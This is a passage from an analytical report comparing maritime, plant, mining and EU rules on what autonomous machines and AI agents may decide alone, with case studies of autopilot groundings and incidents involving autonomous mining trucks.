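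Under the Code, the crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be "always able and prepared to take over" from the software without endangering the task. They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they do. The navigation override has to be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. A stop button that relies on the navigation program would fail if that program froze.

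Only one place may have control at any time, so that two people don't steer at once. Both the ship and the centre must show which place has control. The master should receive alerts at all times. If an emergency alarm sounds, the master and other designated people must be able to take control until the emergency is over.

### What happens outside the operational envelope

The software may run the ship only within the operational envelope, a document that sets limits on area, weather, traffic and communications coverage, and lists which tasks belong to people and which to machines. A traffic limit, for example, might cap the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each system also has its own limits, which the Code calls its operational design domain, and should be able to detect whether it is within them.

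Suppose fog makes the coastal ship's cameras useless, but its radar still works and the ship can sail safely. The ship is then in a degraded state and may continue. If visibility drops below the limit in the envelope, the ship must enter a fallback state, such as moving at a few knots until a remote operator takes over. The owner must define this response beforehand, be able to test it and show that it does not itself create an intolerable risk. If the fallback also fails, perhaps because the engine stops, a contingency plan applies, such as dropping the anchor. A ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state may be in what the Code calls an unsafe state.

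Under the rules, the ship's systems monitor their own limits and raise alerts, and remote operators must also be able to tell when the ship has left its envelope. But operators ashore see the ship's surroundings mostly through its sensors, so a faulty sensor that reports two miles of visibility in thick fog may mislead both them and the software.

If intruders compromise a remote operations centre, the ship should stop taking orders from it. The Code calls for a separate mechanism to cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state until it can reach a secure centre or people take control from another place, possibly aboard the ship. Contact with the first centre resumes only after someone has confirmed that it is secure.

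An uncrewed ship that cuts itself off in this way may briefly work at the top of the ten-step scale, deciding and acting while ignoring people. It therefore matters who can declare a centre compromised, which the Code leaves to the ship's security plan. If only the centre's own staff can do it, an intruder may be able to stop them. If the ship's software can do it too, a false alarm could cut a healthy ship off from its legitimate operators.

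### How a ship gets approval

Approval under the Code has five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. The owner submits a description of how the ship will work, a risk assessment, a list of which tasks people will do and which machines will do, and a test plan. The owner must also list every departure from existing rules and justify each one.

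The standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the Code puts no number on it. Serious collisions are rare, so proving statistically that a ship meets the standard would take a very long time. Flag states will therefore have to rely on analysis of the design and on tests of how the ship handles faults and unexpected inputs. Simulation can support these tests but cannot replace full-scale trials.

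A ship may start work before the trials are complete. Once the owner has tested the individual systems and the flag state has accepted any simulation results, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate for a limited area and period. The owner should also add safeguards during the tests, such as running the ship in a different mode from the final design (for example, with a crew aboard if it is meant to sail without one). One view in the committee was that the draft left unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The adopted text assigns this to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state. Coastal states can still ask for additional safety measures in their own waters.

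Later changes can reopen the approval. A software update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require another survey. A flag state may also need to review the approval if operators at a centre approved for one ship begin to control a second. A long safety record is weaker evidence after the software changes, and these provisions partly address that problem. They work only if the owner recognises and reports significant updates.

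### A lost link at night

Suppose the coastal ship is heading north at 12 knots at two in the morning, with nobody aboard. Another vessel is four nautical miles ahead and four to the right, heading west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in 20 minutes, and the coastal ship's link to shore has just failed.

Under the Code, a single fault should not reduce the link's capacity, so a backup ought to take over. If the backup fails too, the next step depends on the envelope the owner wrote. If the envelope allows for gaps in coverage, the ship is still inside it and the software carries on. If it requires constant contact, the ship has to enter a fallback state. When a security incident caused the failure, the Code calls for a fallback state whatever the envelope allows.

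Meanwhile, the other vessel is getting closer. The international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG, require a ship under power to keep out of the way of another that is crossing from its right, or starboard, side. The coastal ship therefore has to act. How close the vessels will come depends on where the other vessel is and how it moves relative to the ship:

d = |x·v_y − y·v_x| / √(v_x² + v_y²)

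Here x and y are the other vessel's distances to the right and ahead, v_x and v_y are its relative speeds in those two directions, and d is the closest distance between the two vessels. If the ship immediately turns 20 degrees to the right, the relative speeds become about −16.1 and −11.3 knots, d comes to about one mile, and the ship passes safely behind the other vessel.

If the software first spends ten minutes trying to reach someone ashore, x and y fall from four miles to two, and the same turn leaves only half a mile of clearance. To pass a mile clear, the ship would have to turn by about 40 degrees, even ignoring the time it takes to swing round. But the owner let the software turn by no more than 20 degrees, so waiting for a person would leave it needing more authority than it had.

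Even the early turn can conflict with the approved plan. It takes the ship about 1.2 miles to the right of its planned track before the vessels are closest. If the plan allows a deviation of only one mile, the software should alert the master, who can't receive the message while the link is down. The sensible reading is that the ship should turn anyway, because COLREG is a binding treaty and the Code requires compliance with it. If the ship then can't return to its old route, the software isn't allowed to put a new one into effect without the master. It would have to keep the ship safe until the link returned.

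Stopping is not always a safe fallback state, even though it may sound like the safest one. It would probably work in this encounter, because the ship has four miles in which to stop. But if the other vessel were coming from the left, COLREG would require the coastal ship to keep its course and speed while the other vessel gave way. The officer on that vessel might turn to pass behind the ship, expecting it to have moved on, and could steer straight at it if it had stopped. A safe fallback state must therefore let the software continue to avoid collisions, so the software has to make some of its hardest decisions when no one can supervise it.

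The officer on the other vessel may also call by radio to ask what the ship intends to do. Remote operators normally speak through the ship's own radio, which they can't reach without the link, so the officer will hear nothing unless the owner has equipped the software to answer. Under the Code, the master remains responsible even after losing contact, when they can't see the other vessel or steer away from it.

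### Can a machine keep a lookout?

COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and other suitable means. Ships must also act in ample time and with regard for good seamanship, and they may need to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper points out in *Act now, not later* that the regulations are written for a vessel commanded by a master who exercises seamanship.

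Lookout is the easier requirement for a machine to meet. Most academics accept that a ship can satisfy it by technical means, according to *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues*, which also notes that the regulations apply to vessels rather than to masters or crews. A flag state can test this fairly directly by sending out a small wooden boat with weak lights on a rough night and measuring how far away the system detects it. A system that doesn't detect the boat isn't keeping a proper lookout, even if the ship has many cameras.

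Good seamanship is much harder to test. An officer may notice that a yacht is wandering and give it extra room because its skipper seems inexperienced. A programmer has to turn that judgement into numerical rules, such as acting 15 minutes before a predicted pass of less than a mile. These figures might work well in open water but badly in a crowded strait. COLREG also gives few instructions for meeting three vessels at once when avoiding one means turning towards another. The software then has to decide based on its general aims, and a court may later judge that decision by what a careful seaman would have done.

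Supporters of autonomy reasonably reply that if the regulations govern how a ship behaves, "seamanship" doesn't require the machine to think like an officer, only to give a yacht enough room. That is a reason to test the ship's behaviour in many awkward encounters, because we would learn little about how it handles them from a programmer's list of COLREG rules.

IMO's safety committee had concluded in an earlier review of its treaties that COLREG would need amending for ships that make their own decisions, but the Code does not amend it. Autonomous ships must follow the same regulations as conventional ships and have no privilege over them. This protects the crew of a fishing boat, who may not know at night that the lights ahead belong to a ship with nobody aboard. It also means that programmers have to work with rules written for human crews.

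### Objections to the Code, and the drafters' reasons

The requirement for human oversight is the Code's most contested feature. Friedman (2026), working from an advanced draft of the Code, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that this requirement seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under it.

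The contradiction is smaller than it looks. In the adopted text, an autonomous system determines control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". The software can make the decision even with a human on the loop. The text also lets remote operators fill the positions required by the minimum staffing rules, though Friedman sees those rules as a sign that people will remain aboard.

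Her objection is stronger against long unattended passages. If operators must always be prepared to take over, it is unclear whether an officer on the Polaris ore carrier may sleep while the bridge is empty, or whether one operator in a shore centre like those Krogness describes may supervise five ships when two could need help at the same time. The Code requires a centre that runs several ships to have a staffing plan, which the flag states concerned must approve, but it does not set a maximum number of ships per operator.

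The Code also does not define "ample time" in minutes, although experiments can measure how quickly people can take over. If a resting officer needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the traffic, the software has to recognise trouble more than ten minutes ahead. Human control then depends on the software's ability to predict when a person will need to take over.

The committee's report shows why the Code leaves so much open. Some delegations wanted people to stay central in every mode of operation. Another view was that the Code should not create barriers where technology and experience were still developing. The committee postponed a Saudi proposal on how people and automation should interact, and decided that the Code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. One delegation argued that there was too little experience to say whether a remote centre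 could count as part of a ship's bridge, and the adopted text lets each flag state decide.

It is reasonable to wait for evidence before writing detailed rules, since a badly chosen number in a worldwide code could last for decades. But owners can already seek certificates. Each owner proposes how to divide tasks between the master and the software, and each flag state decides whether to accept the proposal. The master is responsible for the ship but may have had no part in either decision.

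Lawyers' main complaint is about who pays after an accident. *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, notes that the Code does not allocate liability, and that the industry has worried since 2017 about the master's role and the division of duties between ship and shore. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a commentary from UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, distinguishes three easily confused matters: the master's responsibility for operating the ship, the accountability of those who design, deploy or operate its software, and legal liability. The Code covers the first and requires software to be traceable to the companies behind it, but leaves liability unresolved.

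Penningtons Manches Cooper gives the example of an autonomous vessel that hits a fishing boat in the open sea, with no master to interview. Under the Code there would at least be a master ashore, and investigators could ask for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the software's decisions. From those they might learn exactly what happened, but not whether the owner, the programmer or the master should pay. The firm doesn't blame IMO for this, because liability was always going to be the hardest question to settle by international agreement.

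Friedman raises two further problems under the law of the sea. A ship could lose its right of innocent passage through territorial waters if its sensors gather information about the coastal state as it passes. This seems a real risk for a vessel that records everything around it. She also suggests that a spill caused directly by a machine might not legally count as pollution, because the convention defines pollution as something that humans introduce. That is less persuasive, since the definition includes what people introduce indirectly, which surely covers an owner who sends out a ship full of oil that later spills.

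### How national rules differ

While the Code remains voluntary, national rules largely determine how much authority a ship's software receives. Japan increases that authority in steps, through its two inspections. Like Japan's first stage, the Code's provisional certificate lets a ship begin work before final approval. The certificate limits where and for how long the ship may operate, whereas Japan's first stage limits what the software may do without people, wherever the ship sails. Japan also applied its inspections to a passenger ferry, a type of ship that the Code does not cover. Its current national programme includes trials with four vessels and two remote centres, according to the committee's report.

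The China Classification Society, which sets technical standards for ships, has written Rules for Intelligent Ships. *From National Rules to Global Norms* compares the society's staffing rules for a class of autonomous ship called L2 with IMO's draft. The paper separates legal obligations that a country cannot change by itself from technical standards that it can. The need for a qualified master would belong to the first group and the layout of a control desk to the second.

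The paper finds that the Chinese staffing requirements face international legal barriers, particularly over the qualifications of remote operators. The Code only partly solves this. It says remote operators should be at least as qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires and should have additional training for remote work. IMO plans to write guidance on that training during the experience-building phase and binding standards later. Until then, one country may not accept a remote operator whom another considers qualified.

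British practice, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes it, involves more discussion of individual projects. The firm advises developers to approach UKMI early, because UKMI can help them plan a regulatory route for a research vessel, a trial or a large uncrewed ship. This suits unusual designs that no standard rule would fit, but two owners could end up with different limits on similar software, and outsiders might struggle to find out why.

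These differences might tempt an owner to register a ship wherever the government requires least. Under the Code, a ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state must be fully satisfied that the ship complies before issuing another. But the Code gives so few numbers that two governments could examine the same ship and reasonably disagree about how far its software may turn the rudder on its own.

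## What may a machine decide under the rules for mines and plants?

Mines and plants have no single code comparable to the MASS Code for cargo ships. To find out what software may decide alone, an owner has to combine workplace safety law, product rules for machinery, technical standards and government advice, and the mix varies by jurisdiction. Some of this variety makes sense, because a mine owner can close a road to everyone else, while ships from different countries share the same waters and need common rules. But most of the rules on land concern how companies build machines or run sites, so they often only imply the limits on a machine's authority.

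### Advice on AI in plant controls

The closest thing to a common position on plants is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA published in December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop, but do not tell them to forbid it. An owner could follow the advice by requiring a person to approve every valve movement, or by letting the software move the valve within a narrow range, and the guidance contains no test for choosing between them.

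The agencies worry most that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They are especially wary of AI that changes the control logic, the rules by which a controller turns measurements into actions. In the reactor loop described earlier, the controller opened the steam valve by 2 percent for each degree of error. If an agent raised that figure to 6 percent, the controller would open the valve by 18 percent instead of 6 when the reactor was three degrees too cool, and every later correction would also be three times as large.

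For such cases, CISA recommends intervention points, where the process waits for a person. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger one. The owner of this reactor might let the agent adjust the figure by up to a tenth on its own, but require an engineer to approve any larger change first.

Owners should also be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. This fallback is only useful if somebody can still run the plant without the AI. The agencies warn that operators lose manual skills when they rely on it heavily, and suggest training them to check its output against other instruments and their own senses. They want buyers' contracts with vendors to secure the power to switch AI features off. They also want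 logs to record the AI under its own identity, so an investigator can tell whether a person or the software closed a valve.

The firmest advice, from CISA, is that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because language models can produce plausible but false information. "Almost certainly" allows a few exceptions, and "safety decisions" allows more, because the guidance defines safety as physical safety but does not list which decisions count. Shutting down an overheating reactor plainly counts. Choosing a setpoint that brings the reactor closer to its shutdown temperature probably should too, though a vendor could call that optimisation.

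The agencies also state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the part of safety that depends on control and protective equipment working correctly. Humans must therefore make sure that an emergency valve works, but the valve can still close without anyone's approval.

The guidance is voluntary and does not override any legal duties, which come from older and more general rules. In the United States, for instance, a 1992 process-safety rule that does not mention AI requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to review a change in technology before they make it. Many plants also follow the functional safety standards IEC 61508 and 61511 for their protective systems. Standards for AI itself offer limited help, because CISA finds that the current international ones mostly suit office computing.

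The agent at Yokkaichi would meet this advice fairly well because it has fixed limits and backups, although Japan's agencies did not help write the advice. But it sets two valves on one column without approval. Calling that "limited" control seems fair, though it is a matter of judgement.

### Driverless machines in Western Australia

Mines have had more specific rules for longer. According to PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes*, Western Australia approved the world's first code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015 because the state's mining law did not specifically cover such machines. The state's regulator, mine operators and equipment makers wrote the code together, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum published it as *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It covers driverless trucks, loaders, drills and bulldozers in surface and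 underground mines, except underground coal mines. It does not apply to remote operations centres, though the MASS Code covers the equivalent centres for ships.

Under the code, an autonomous machine carries out its tasks "within a set of defined operations without human intervention or direct control". Nobody has to approve each trip or turn. The code instead controls where the machine works, who can get near it and who may change it.

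A mine's first priority should be to keep driverless machines apart from people and crewed vehicles where possible, and it should consider separate roads for light vehicles. This follows the usual ranking in workplace safety, which puts removing a hazard above telling people to be careful around it. Keeping drivers off a driverless truck's road removes the risk that they will misread the screen that shows where the truck is going.

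Some people still have to go in to refuel machines, repair them or inspect the road, so the mine has to control the area with managed entry points, barriers and signs. Switching an area between crewed and driverless work is also a risk, and the code recommends procedures for checking that the area is clear and acknowledging the switch.

Change management is the third safeguard. The mine should approve any change to the system's design or settings beforehand, test the system afterwards, keep a log and prevent unauthorised changes. Maps need the same controls as software, since a truck may drive into the wrong area if somebody forgets to update a survey plan.

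The overall standard is that the mine should be at least as safe as a crewed mine could reasonably be, even when the machines lose communications. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum did not set a numerical threshold for this, and neither did the IMO for its equivalent standard for ships. If part of the system fails, the system should shut down to a safe condition.

The code's list of reportable incidents shows which failures the regulator worried about. A mine had to report a truck that moved without a command, or that failed to stop, slow down or change direction when commanded, but not one that failed to start. This rule is sensible in a pit, where a parked truck mostly costs money, but it would not suit a ship, which can drift onto rocks when its engine fails to start.

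A company had to submit a plan to the regulator before opening a driverless mine, and an addendum before introducing driverless machines at an existing one. The plan described the system's limitations, its safety functions and how people would interact with it. Most of the code's own content was advice, marked by the word "should". A company could use another method if it was at least as safe, but a court could treat the code as evidence of what the company ought to have known.

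Western Australia has changed its mine safety law since the 2015 code was issued. Regulations from 2022 require a mine to have a safety management system before work begins, according to Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022). The regulator's web page for the code, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, still cites the old 1994 Act. The code's advice remains useful, and a government listing, ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, describes it as a way to help meet current duties. But a mine manager has to read the code alongside the newer law, because the code was written for the old Act.

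The international standard ISO 17757 covers the same machines. In September 2014, while it was still in draft, the committee responsible for it met the code's drafters to keep the two documents consistent. The International Organization for Standardization published the standard in 2017 and revised it in 2019. It sets safety requirements for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines and for the systems they depend on, such as positioning, obstacle detection and communications. It also uses the idea of an autonomous operating zone, an area where machines are permitted to run by themselves. An ISO standard has no legal force of its own, but a mine can demand compliance in a purchase contract.

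### Two trucks that drove off

An incident in Western Australia shows why area control has to cover times when people have good reason to enter. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the department then responsible for mine safety, describes two driverless trucks that stopped after a communications trailer failed. Two operators went to recover them by hand.

The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the software was keeping a protective bubble around those vehicles. Staff believed that the trucks themselves had lost contact and could not resume driving on their own. They deactivated the other vehicles one by one. When the last bubble disappeared, the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove on, just as two operators were about to board. One got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

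The trucks' software allowed them to resume their last command once the obstruction had gone, and the people beside them didn't realise this. A stopped truck may be switched off or waiting, and it is safe to climb onto only when it is switched off. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also found that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and wanted mines that permit this to assess the risks.

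### European rules for machines that move and learn

A company selling a driverless truck to a mine in Sweden or Finland faces a different kind of rule, which applies to the machine's maker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies in every member state from 20 January 2027, but does not cover seagoing ships. The directive it replaces was written on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, and had no provisions for machines without either.

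Under the European rule, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, or carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both if the maker's risk assessment requires it. Western Australia prefers to separate machines from people where possible, while the European rule accepts good detection as an alternative. The European approach gives the software more to decide, because a truck that shares its space with people has to recognise them.

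The European Union lets one person supervise the machine remotely without watching it all the time, but the machine must not operate if the supervisory function is off. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. Even then, the machine's control system must carry out its safety functions by itself. For example, a truck should not start while a mechanic is standing in front of it, even if the supervisor orders it to.

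This reverses the usual arrangement, in which rules restrict the machine and the person has the final say. There is good reason for it, because the truck's sensors may detect more of what is beside the wheels than someone at a distant screen can. But the supervisor may use these three commands only when able to see the working area, directly or indirectly, and when the protective devices are working. Read literally, the rule would bar a supervisor whose camera failed from stopping the truck just when stopping it seemed wisest. The drafters can hardly have intended that, and a careful maker would have the truck stop itself if the camera feed is lost.

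The regulation also restricts what a machine may learn. It applies special rules to safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning they change through machine learning. A safety function reduces a risk, for example by detecting a pedestrian and braking. The maker has to set the function's limits in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. A truck could learn to take bends more smoothly, but it must not learn to ignore shapes that might be people.

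Such machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. They must record data about safety decisions made by software, and the maker must ensure that these records are kept for a year. Records of safety software versions must be kept for five years. According to the European Parliament, an independent body must assess self-evolving safety functions, so the maker can't certify them itself.

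It is less clear whether a model that finished learning before sale counts as self-evolving. If a maker used a fixed model, like the one at Yokkaichi, to detect people, the danger would come from what it had failed to learn, and independent assessment would be just as valuable. It is also unclear how much of a chemical plant the regulation covers. The regulation defines machinery mainly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, assembled for a particular purpose. A pump fits that definition, but a distillation column probably does not.

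### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of what other rules leave out. Article 14 requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

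Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The necessary oversight depends on the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is, so a human on the loop can be enough. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the article requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for systems that control valves or pumps.

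The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical plants or mines. An agent that protects a pump at a waterworks could therefore be high-risk, while the same agent protecting an identical pump at a chlorine factory is not, at least under this heading. The distinction is based on how many people depend on a service, which is a poor measure of how many people an accident could kill.

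The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's introduction, systems meant solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation have no safety function.

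Suppose a waterworks uses an agent to dose chlorine as cheaply as possible. Its maker could describe the purpose as optimisation, which would keep the agent out of the first half of the definition. But an overdose could harm the people who drink the water, so the agent should still qualify under the second half. That seems the better reading, because the introduction can help interpret the definition but can't remove part of it. Until a regulator or court confirms this, makers will be tempted to rely on their own description of the agent's purpose.

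None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. They now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct application to machines and told the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without abolishing them, but warns that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The main Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027.

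The AI Act also largely exempts older systems. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some publicly run waterworks, must still comply by 2 August 2030. For other systems, the exemption gives makers a reason to keep an old design even when a redesign would make it safer.

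### The rules side by side

| Rules | What a machine may decide alone | Required or recommended human role | Means of stopping | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance for plants | Limited control actions; almost certainly no safety decisions by language models | Take part in critical decisions; step in when AI changes control logic | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Voluntary |
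| Western Australia's mining code | Driving and other work within defined operations and areas | Control access, approve changes, supervise the work | Shutdown to a safe condition after a failure; emergency procedures to shut down machines and isolate the area | Mostly advice, which courts could use as evidence |
| EU Machinery Regulation, for mobile machines | Movement and work within a defined task and space | Supervise remotely, though not continuously | Remote stop by the supervisor; automatic protection in the machine | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
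| EU AI Act, for critical infrastructure | No fixed list; oversight has to match the risk and the autonomy | Understand, monitor and, if necessary, reverse the system's decisions | Stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | Binding from 2 December 2027 |

The only entirely voluntary document has the strongest preference for a human in the loop. The two European laws let a machine act without human approval and deal mainly with its limits, its design and how to stop it. An owner who hears that "the rules require human oversight" should ask what the human has to do, which may be no more than watching a screen from time to time.

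### What operators object to, and how regulators answer

Operators can fairly object that requiring approval reduces efficiency. If operators at Yokkaichi had to approve the agent's settings as often as they once adjusted the valves by hand, they would make about 35,000 approvals a year for one column. The plant would lose some of the benefit of automation, and operators would probably begin approving settings out of habit.

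CISA replies that people bring context to a decision, catch errors and stay in practice for an emergency. The first two points are strong for rare and important decisions but weak for routine ones, such as the 35,000th valve setting. The third is only partly right, since approving a machine's choices gives little practice in making them. A plant that wants its operators to keep their skills would do better to let them run the column by hand for a few shifts a year.

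Requiring human approval can also make work less safe, because a person may be too slow, as on an electricity grid, or may be put in danger, as in a mine. The two operators in Western Australia were at risk because they had gone to take over from the machines. DMIRS responded with tighter rules for approaching a truck, and suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so that nobody has to board them. Remote control keeps a person in charge of the recovery but off the road, which is better than letting the trucks restart by themselves or sending someone to climb aboard.

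European machine makers have also complained about uncertainty. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), a joint industry paper, warned that people might interpret and apply some of the Machinery Regulation's new requirements in different ways. The industry wanted the AI provisions postponed by at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy.

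Legislators gave the industry part of what it wanted. They accepted that the AI Act had become a heavier burden than they had expected, and spared machine makers from complying with two overlapping laws. But they kept the Machinery Regulation's starting date and its existing limits on what a machine may learn. Until AI standards exist under that regulation, makers may rely on suitable standards written for the AI Act.

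The industry's concern about the missing standards is reasonable, because an independent assessor without an agreed test may demand too much from one maker and too little from another. But waiting also has a drawback. A learning machine that goes on sale in Europe in 2027 will need limits on its task and movement, and an autonomous mobile one will generally need a remote supervisor who can stop it. Until August 2028, however, the law may not require its maker to design it to help the supervisor notice when it is wrong.

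## What do accidents show about machines that acted and people who overruled them?

Regulators who let a machine act alone usually rely on a person to notice trouble and take over, or on the machine to fall back to a safe state. Official investigators have examined many accidents in which one of these safeguards failed. Most of the machines involved were older automation that followed fixed rules, and even the driverless mining machines went wrong for reasons that had little to do with machine learning. The accidents are therefore poor evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, but better evidence of what happens when a machine has authority and the people around it misunderstand what it is doing.

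### Two ships on autopilot

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot, an example of older automation, used positions from a GPS receiver and could steer along a programmed track and correct for wind and current without anyone's approval. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's compass and speed without accounting for sideways drift. The autopilot's software could not detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimate as if it were a satellite fix.

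Wind and waves then pushed the ship west. The error reached 17 nautical miles in about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile an hour, which is too gradual for anyone on the bridge to feel.

The receiver chirped for one second as a warning, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about the size of a playing card. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The NTSB noted that the autopilot had its own, louder alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. This was a sensible check on a satellite fix, but once the cable had failed, it compared two dead-reckoning estimates that agreed, so the alarm did not sound.

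The crew had better evidence than the GPS. A second receiver, using radio signals from land, showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. But the officers treated it as a backup and plotted their hourly positions from GPS. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, though glare kept him from seeing the buoy itself. Lookouts later reported red lights not normally visible from those lanes, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer did nothing about either report. He also falsely told the master that he had seen the next buoy. His reason was that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

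When the ship veered unexpectedly at about 22:20, the second officer switched to manual steering. The override worked, but five minutes later the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was killed or injured. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on several cues, as well as the training the owner provided and the design of the bridge equipment. Spreading the blame seems fair, because the officers ignored what was outside the window and the equipment gave them a false reason to do so.

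On 5 October 2024, the officers of the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui did not realise that the autopilot was on. It was holding a heading of 340 degrees, towards a reef off Samoa. This was also older automation, which held a heading by swivelling the ship's azimuth thrusters, propellers that can turn to push in any direction. The Royal New Zealand Navy's *Court of Inquiry* gives the sequence below, taken from the ship's data recorder.

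| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot takes over steering, with the ship heading for the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer in charge tries to turn right, and the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:57 | He reports that he has no steering to starboard |
| 18:17:00 | He has ordered full power astern, and the thrusters still push the ship ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge |
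| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Someone disengages the autopilot, and the crew regains full control |

The Chief of Navy told RNZ (2024) that the crew believed the thruster controls had failed. The court found no evidence of a steering or control failure. Recorder data suggest that the officer's levers still controlled the thrusters' power while the autopilot controlled their direction. He ordered more power to pull the ship back, but this drove it faster towards the reef. Splitting control this way was worse than leaving all of it to either the officer or the autopilot.

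The officers of HMNZS Manawanui thought the thrusters had failed, but the ship was still on autopilot. They could have saved it by following the drill for a thruster failure, which begins with taking the ship out of autopilot. They had three minutes and 12 seconds after the first failed turn before the ship hit the reef. All 75 people aboard escaped, and the ship sank the next day. The officer in charge held the navy's certification for this ship, but the captain and the supervisor beside him did not, and the supervisor had not completed all the thruster training. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking* (2025) lists 12 contributing factors in addition to the direct causes.

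The MASS Code's requirement that an override be simple, immediate and independent would not have helped much here, because disengaging the autopilot restored control within seconds once somebody thought of it. The officers first had to realize that a machine was steering, and experiments would have to measure how quickly people can do that.

### Mining machines and the people near them

Driverless haul trucks are more like AI agents than an autopilot is, because their software assigns routes, responds to traffic and brakes for obstacles. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes a collision in which that software carried out its instructions. A control room operator told a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop around to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked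 it on the ground.

During a night shift at a mine in Western Australia, an autonomous truck collided with a water cart coming the other way. The cart driver had a screen that could show the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart while travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart driver suffered minor injuries. The mine had in effect allowed the truck to use a road that other road users didn't know existed. WorkSafe Western Australia blamed poor control over changes to the road plan, among other causes.

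After a communications trailer failed, the two trucks drove off as operators were about to board them. This incident involved a similar gap between the information in the software and what people knew. The trucks were waiting in "exception" mode, not the "suspended" mode in which people may approach them. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators did not look at the lights. DMIRS suggested that earlier communications trouble may have made the operators less alert to the danger. The trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard.

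The bulldozers at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales were programmed machines with little autonomy. An operator in a trailer set up a pushing task in a strip of ground called a slot, and the bulldozer repeated it for up to 12 passes without intervention. One person watched several machines. On 27 May 2019, a 120-tonne excavator with a driver in the cab moved into slot 16 just as a bulldozer was reversing up it, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019).

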